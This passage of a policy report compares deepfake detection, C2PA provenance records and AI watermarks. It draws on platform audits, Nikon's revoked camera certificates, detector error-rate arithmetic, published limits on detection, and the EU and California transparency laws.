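The clearest evidence of how provenance records fared in practice comes from The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Reporters generated a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with default settings. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, but the notice was in a description they had to click to see, and it did not mention AI. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own four of the main platforms involved, sat on C2PA's steering committee.

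The test used only one clip, but platforms process uploads automatically, so the result was probably typical of similar files at the time. In a larger audit the same month, the online publication Indicator checked for labels instead of surviving records. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate for images, at 55%.

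By March 2026 most platforms had improved. Indicator posted more than 200 new items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. IPTC compared the results with the kinds of metadata each company used, which account for many of the failures.

| Platform | AI items labeled, March 2026 | Marks it missed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Meta's metadata |
| Pinterest | 67% | Google's Content Credentials |
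| YouTube | about 50% | Meta's metadata, among others |
| TikTok | about 33% | Meta's metadata, among others |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Content Credentials |

LinkedIn recognized everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Pinterest could read OpenAI's records and Meta's metadata, but not the more complex version of the standard that Google used. If each company's tools made about a third of the items, this explains why both platforms scored 67%. Most of the failures in the table therefore came from incompatibility or lack of effort, which companies could fix without any advance in cryptography. The audit was also an easy test because it used only tools from companies that had promised to mark their output.

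LinkedIn displays a pin that opens a summary of an image's Content Credentials, but IPTC found that LinkedIn strips the full record from the displayed image, so readers can't verify the record themselves and have to trust LinkedIn's summary.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

Even when a provenance record survives, it can be false, as Nikon's case shows. In August 2025 the company released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. Within days the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw, and he later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airplane. Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). It also told photographers that their existing credentials no longer counted as proof, even for genuine photographs.

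Revocation alone did not solve the problem, because the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default and still accepted the pug picture as validly signed. When Horshack turned on revocation checking, the picture failed. Cameras that had not reconnected to Nikon's service could also continue signing pictures.

C2PA generally responds to such cases by saying that the standard sets requirements and manufacturers are responsible for meeting them. This is a fair account of where the fault lay, since the hash and the signature worked as designed. In 2025 C2PA opened a conformance program that vets products before they can get a certificate from its trust list. Each certificate records how secure the product is, but a reader sees only the word "valid", which is no more reliable than the least secure camera on the list and the least thorough checking tool. C2PA says it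 has not commissioned an independent review of its specifications, although it points to published reviews by NIST and by the intelligence agencies of the US and four allies.

### Adoption and the privacy objections

Support for signing media with Content Credentials has grown faster than support for reading them. Leica, Nikon, Sony and Canon have released cameras that can write the credentials, although Canon (2026) did not start its service for news organizations until May, with two camera models in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Sony's service for individual photographers does not cover video. Google's Pixel phones support the standard, and Samsung applies it to pictures edited with AI on its Galaxy S25. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcasts, and the British government is trialing Content Credentials on some of its own material, according to Government Communications'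 *Content Credentials*. C2PA has also taken its specification to ISO, the international standards body, as ISO 22144.

Most people who see a signed picture won't know it is signed. IPTC notes that browsers don't display Content Credentials unless the user installs an extension. A newsroom pays from hundreds to a few thousand dollars a year for the identity certificate, and more to fit signing into its production system. Nobody routinely signs live video yet.

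As people attach and keep more records, the risk grows for those who need to stay anonymous, because a record can include a precise location and the creator's name. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that the standard lets people redact some assertions but not others, and that products can override its privacy guidance. The report also cites a study of possible harms in which C2PA acknowledges that redacted information may remain accessible and that governments might abuse the system.

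Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker has footage of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. She uses editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it, and she gave the software her name, email address and country when she installed it. The software could reveal who she is, although she never used AI.

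C2PA responds that its system is opt-in, allows redaction and does not require a creator's identity. The identity statement comes from a separate specification by another group. These are real protections, but the opt-in rule fails when someone else makes the choice, as the filmmaker's distributors did for her. IPTC acknowledges that many tools do not yet support redaction properly, which is one reason it tells newsrooms to delete old records before publishing. A newsroom can then verify a source privately and sign the footage in its own name. This would work for the filmmaker if she trusted the newsroom with her identity, but not for a witness who posts a video directly to a social network.

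## Detection, provenance or watermarks: the arguments tested

When a witness posts an unsigned video to a social network, viewers can check only its content. Supporters of detection want tools for checking it, while supporters of provenance records and watermarks want to make such cases rarer.

### The case for detection

The case for detection rests on two premises. The first is that people who set out to deceive will not label their fakes, so others must be able to recognize a fake without its maker's help. This premise is hard to dispute. Some fakers will carelessly leave a commercial generator's mark in place, but anyone who knows about the marks can choose a generator that doesn't add them.

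The other premise is that the defender has the easier job. DARPA argued that a comprehensive set of detectors for semantic inconsistencies would force a falsifier to get every detail right, while a defender would need to find only one or a few mistakes.

But genuine media contain oddities too. Real people wear mismatched earrings, and honest reporters get dates wrong. Suppose an analyst runs 20 independent checks, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, and treats any flag as proof of a fake. A genuine item passes all 20 with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so the analyst wrongly flags about 18% of genuine items. Meeting SemaFor's final target of 5% would require each check to wrongly flag no more than about one genuine item in 400, and a threshold that strict would let more fakes through.

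In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) ran three open-source detectors on 2,000 AI-generated images from X and 2,000 genuine photographs from Flickr. When a flag from any one detector was enough to classify an image as AI-generated, they caught 95.7% of the AI images but wrongly flagged 20.7% of the photographs. If the detectors' mistakes were independent, their individual false-positive rates would give a combined rate of about 21%, so the assumption of independence was nearly right here.

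A defender can require two flags before treating an item as fake. In the 20-check example, this cuts false alarms from 18% to 1.7%, but it also lets a falsifier make one mistake without being caught. DARPA's argument holds in this weaker form, provided that fakes contain several mistakes that software can find. In 2021 Turek said only that it was "currently" very difficult for generators to get all the semantics right, and SemaFor's own tools later did worst on semantic tasks.

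Forgers can also run the checks themselves. SemaFor's tools caught 71% of deepfake videos on average. Someone with a copy of a detector with that success rate could keep generating new versions of a video until one passed. If each version had an independent 29% chance of passing, this would take three or four attempts on average.

Most flags will also be false alarms if fakes are rare, as the results of Meta's contest implied. If 1,000 of a million videos are fake, a detector with a p(D) of 0.71 and an assumed false-positive rate of 5% would flag 710 fakes and 49,950 genuine videos. About one flag in 71 would be right.

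The usual reply is that a flag need not be a final judgment. DARPA presented the tools as a way for analysts to filter and prioritize media for review, and the detector is useful for that purpose because it cuts the number of videos to review by 95% and makes fakes 14 times as common among those that remain. But reviewing the flagged videos at two minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, and reviewers would never see the 290 fakes the detector missed.

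The reply works much better for videos that someone already has reason to doubt. If 500 of 1,000 such videos are fake, the same detector correctly flags 355 of them and wrongly flags 25 real ones. Detection therefore makes more sense as an investigator's tool than as an automatic label on everything people post.

### The case for provenance records

The Content Authenticity Initiative and C2PA prefer proving what is real to detecting what is fake. They argue that detectors will fall behind as generators improve, while more convincing fakes won't make a signature easier to forge.

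The best-known theoretical support for the first part comes from Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*. They proved a limit on every possible detector:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV is the total variation distance between human and machine output, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of outputs. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its detection rate, p(D), can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of machine texts. Averaging this ceiling, capped at 100%, over all false-positive rates gives the formula. A TV of 0.1 limits AUC to just under 0.6, and an AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55.

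The proof is sound, but it does not show that the total variation distance (TV) will shrink. Sadasivan and colleagues found some evidence that more advanced language models come closer to human text, though they note that TV is hard to estimate. For images, the winner of the 2026 NTIRE contest reached an AUC of 0.997 on undistorted pictures, which the formula allows only if the TV between the contest's real and generated pictures was at least 0.92. Images that look real to people can still differ greatly from photographs in ways that software can measure.

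Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit applies to a single sample. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. Small differences add up, so the total variation distance (TV) between collections of human and machine text approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows. In their formula, the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving that distance roughly quadruples the number needed. With a TV of 0.1, reaching an AUC of 0.9 takes on the order of a few hundred samples.

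This keeps detection possible for bot accounts, but not for a single student essay or one short clip of a politician, where there are no more samples to collect. The simplest version of the proof also assumes that the samples are independent and all come from the same source, which isn't true when a person writes some posts and generates others.

Both results describe an ideal detector that knows exactly how likely each source is to produce each text. Real detectors have to learn this from examples, and they failed in public tests largely because the material was unfamiliar. Retraining recovered much of the lost performance. The tests therefore support the premise that detectors tend to lag behind new generators. Provenance supporters often rely on a stronger premise, that detectors must fall further and further behind, which nobody has shown.

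### What a missing record tells a viewer

Some supporters of provenance hope that once signing is common, people will treat unsigned media as suspect. How reasonable this is depends on the share of genuine items, s, that arrive with their provenance records intact. If fakes never have a record, and a share 1 − s of genuine items also lack one, then a missing record multiplies the odds that an item is fake by 1/(1 − s).

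If s is 5%, the multiplier is 1.05, and a missing record is almost no evidence that an item is fake. If s is 95%, the multiplier is 20. Even then, if only one item in 1,000 was fake to begin with, an unsigned item has only about a 2% chance of being fake.

Signing more pictures at the camera doesn't raise s unless the record also reaches the viewer. All eight platforms in The Washington Post's test removed the record, so s was probably close to zero for their users at the time. The value of s can also differ greatly between people. If nearly every news agency signs its pictures and hardly any resident of a besieged city does, the overall multiplier is badly wrong for a resident's video.

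A valid record is usually better evidence than a missing one, though the pug picture signed by a Nikon camera shows that fakes can carry valid records too. If 5% of genuine items and 1% of fakes carried valid camera records, finding one would make an item's odds of being genuine five times higher. If 95% of genuine items carried them and the share of fakes stayed at 1%, the odds would be 95 times higher. As adoption grows, both valid and missing records become stronger evidence, but people trying to prove that a picture is real benefit much earlier.

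### The case for watermarks

Google and OpenAI mark what their AI generators produce, on the theory that a generator's maker is best placed to identify its output. The maker can mark every item and measure the checking software's false-positive rate.

Ali's experiment partly supports this. He ran 200 of the AI images from X through OpenAI's public checker. X had removed all signed records, but the checker found the SynthID watermark in 36 of the images. All 36 were among the 55 images posted on or after April 25, 2026, when OpenAI seems to have begun adding the watermark, so 65% of that group had it. The other 19 may have been made before then or may have lost the watermark. The checker found no watermark in 200 genuine photographs, although a sample that small can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 1.8%.

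Determined attackers can do more damage to watermarks than a social network can. Sadasivan and colleagues used software to paraphrase watermarked passages of about 300 tokens (words or parts of words) several times. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of passages the detector caught fell from 99.3% to 9.7%, often with only a slight loss of quality. They also queried a model repeatedly and learned enough about its watermark to write text that the detector wrongly attributed to the model.

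Attackers can add noise to a picture and then clean it up with a diffusion model, which tends to remove faint watermarks. Christodorescu and colleagues also describe a general impossibility result. An attacker who can make small changes to an item, and can tell whether each one has preserved its quality, can eventually remove any watermark. Watermarks are still useful because most people who share AI images won't bother to remove them, but a missing watermark is weak evidence that a file is genuine.

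The larger gap is that not every generator adds a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that watermarking can prevent misuse only if all the major generators use it, because otherwise people will choose one that doesn't. Many capable models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. If separate software adds the watermark after generation, the user can skip that step. Some developers instead build the watermark into the model's parameters, which makes it harder to avoid, but the attacks on finished files still work. Watermarks therefore work best for companies that run their own generators and want people to recognize the output.

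### Four cases

The table applies the three methods to files that an editor might plausibly receive.

| Case | Detector | Provenance record | Watermark check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine photo with a false caption | Usually no sign of a fake | May show the real date or place | No mark |
| Unsigned war-zone video | An uncertain score | None | No mark |
| Unmarked fake from an open-weight model | May catch it | None | No mark |
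| Openly recorded AI edit | May flag it | Names the tool and the action | May show that AI was used |

If somebody posts a genuine photograph of a 2019 flood as a picture of this week's storm, a detector that finds no manipulation is right, but that result could make the false story more convincing. The photograph's provenance record would expose the lie if it included the date and survived the upload. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) warns that technical checks can lend false credibility to real content taken out of context. An editor would do better to search for earlier copies of the picture.

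The war-zone video is harder because it may be the only footage of an event. None of the methods can prove it genuine. A detector might wrongly flag it, particularly after compression, and the people the video incriminates can dismiss it as AI whatever the detector finds. Ali calls this tactic the "liar's dividend", a term from the legal scholars Chesney and Citron. Treating unsigned media as suspect would make the tactic easier. The editor has to compare the buildings, weather and sounds with maps, forecasts and other footage. SemaFor was meant to automate this work but mostly couldn't.

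Fakes made with open-weight models are the best argument for continued work on detectors, since they carry no watermark or provenance record to check. An editor using a detector has a good chance of identifying a fully generated still image that has been through little processing, but a worse chance with video.

Detection is the least useful method for the AI edit. If a magazine removes a lamppost from a street scene and records the change, a detector may correctly flag the picture and make an honest publisher look like a forger. The record shows what was changed. But software could describe removing a protester in much the same words as removing a lamppost, so the editor still has to judge whether the edit changed the picture's meaning.

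### Combining the methods

No method handles all four cases, so most official advice is to combine methods. Turek and his co-authors suggest starting from the likely attackers. DARPA's MediFor program charted the skill and resources that different adversaries would need for each kind of falsification. Christodorescu and colleagues propose using such analysis to find where provenance records and watermarks are needed. For example, a company might watermark a popular image app against casual misuse, while an intelligence agency would still need detectors for a hostile state's private generator. The chart was only notional, and they call for research to quantify such threats.

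NIST likewise concluded that no technique is a full solution. It suggested that provenance records and watermarks may suit the general public, while detectors may suit trained analysts. For high-risk uses such as election security and defense, it recommended several layers of protection. In their 2025 guidance on Content Credentials, the US National Security Agency and allied agencies also favored combining signed records with watermarks. Microsoft did the same in its 2026 report on media authentication. Using both gives two ways to identify media whose makers cooperate, but it doesn't help identify a fake that has neither.

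The evidence for combining several detectors is weaker than it looks, because reducing false positives also meant missing more AI images. In Ali's main test, requiring two of the three detectors to agree cut false positives from 20.7% to 1.7%, but the share of AI images caught fell from 95.7% to 69.5%. Requiring all three to agree eliminated false positives but caught only 6.5% of AI images.

On a subset of 400 images, Ali added the SynthID check and a commercial detector from Hive Moderation. A rule requiring any two flags then caught 91.5% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 2% of the genuine ones. Hive's detector alone caught 84% and wrongly flagged none, so a court might reasonably prefer it to the two-flag rule. Ali acknowledges that he did not compare agreement between detectors with setting a stricter threshold on one. His AI images also came from X in 2026 and his genuine ones from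 Flickr between 2004 and 2014, so the detectors may have picked up differences in age or processing.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers in the European Union and California have mostly chosen to require marking at the source. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to add machine-readable marks to audio, images, video and text. Organizations that use these systems must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. These duties began on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until December 2 to meet the marking duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

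The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers a voluntary way to comply. It calls for at least two methods in most cases, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). Files that can hold metadata need a signed, time-stamped statement that AI made them, and the content needs a hidden watermark. Text of under 200 tokens is exempt from the watermark. The European Commission reported that about 190 organizations had signed the code by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Black Forest Labs and Mistral, which both release open-weight models, also signed.

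The law still leaves a gap for open-weight models. Its marking duties apply to AI systems rather than to the models inside them, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. Reed Smith's *Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content* adds that the duties cover open-source systems, but that the Commission's guidelines distinguish these from components such as models. A company that builds an image app on a downloaded model has to mark the app's output, but a developer who published only the model apparently does not. Someone who runs the model at home to make fakes is unlikely to mark them.

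California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on August 2, 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), it applies to generative AI services with more than one million monthly users. These services must put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free public detection tool. The law does not cover text. Each violation can cost $5,000 a day, according to Terms.Law (2026).

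From January 1, 2027, California will also require large online platforms to detect provenance data and show it to users. This could make provenance records much more useful, since most of them are now lost on platforms. Websites that offer generative AI systems or their weights for download will have duties from the same day, which brings California's law closer than the EU's to the source of unmarked fakes.
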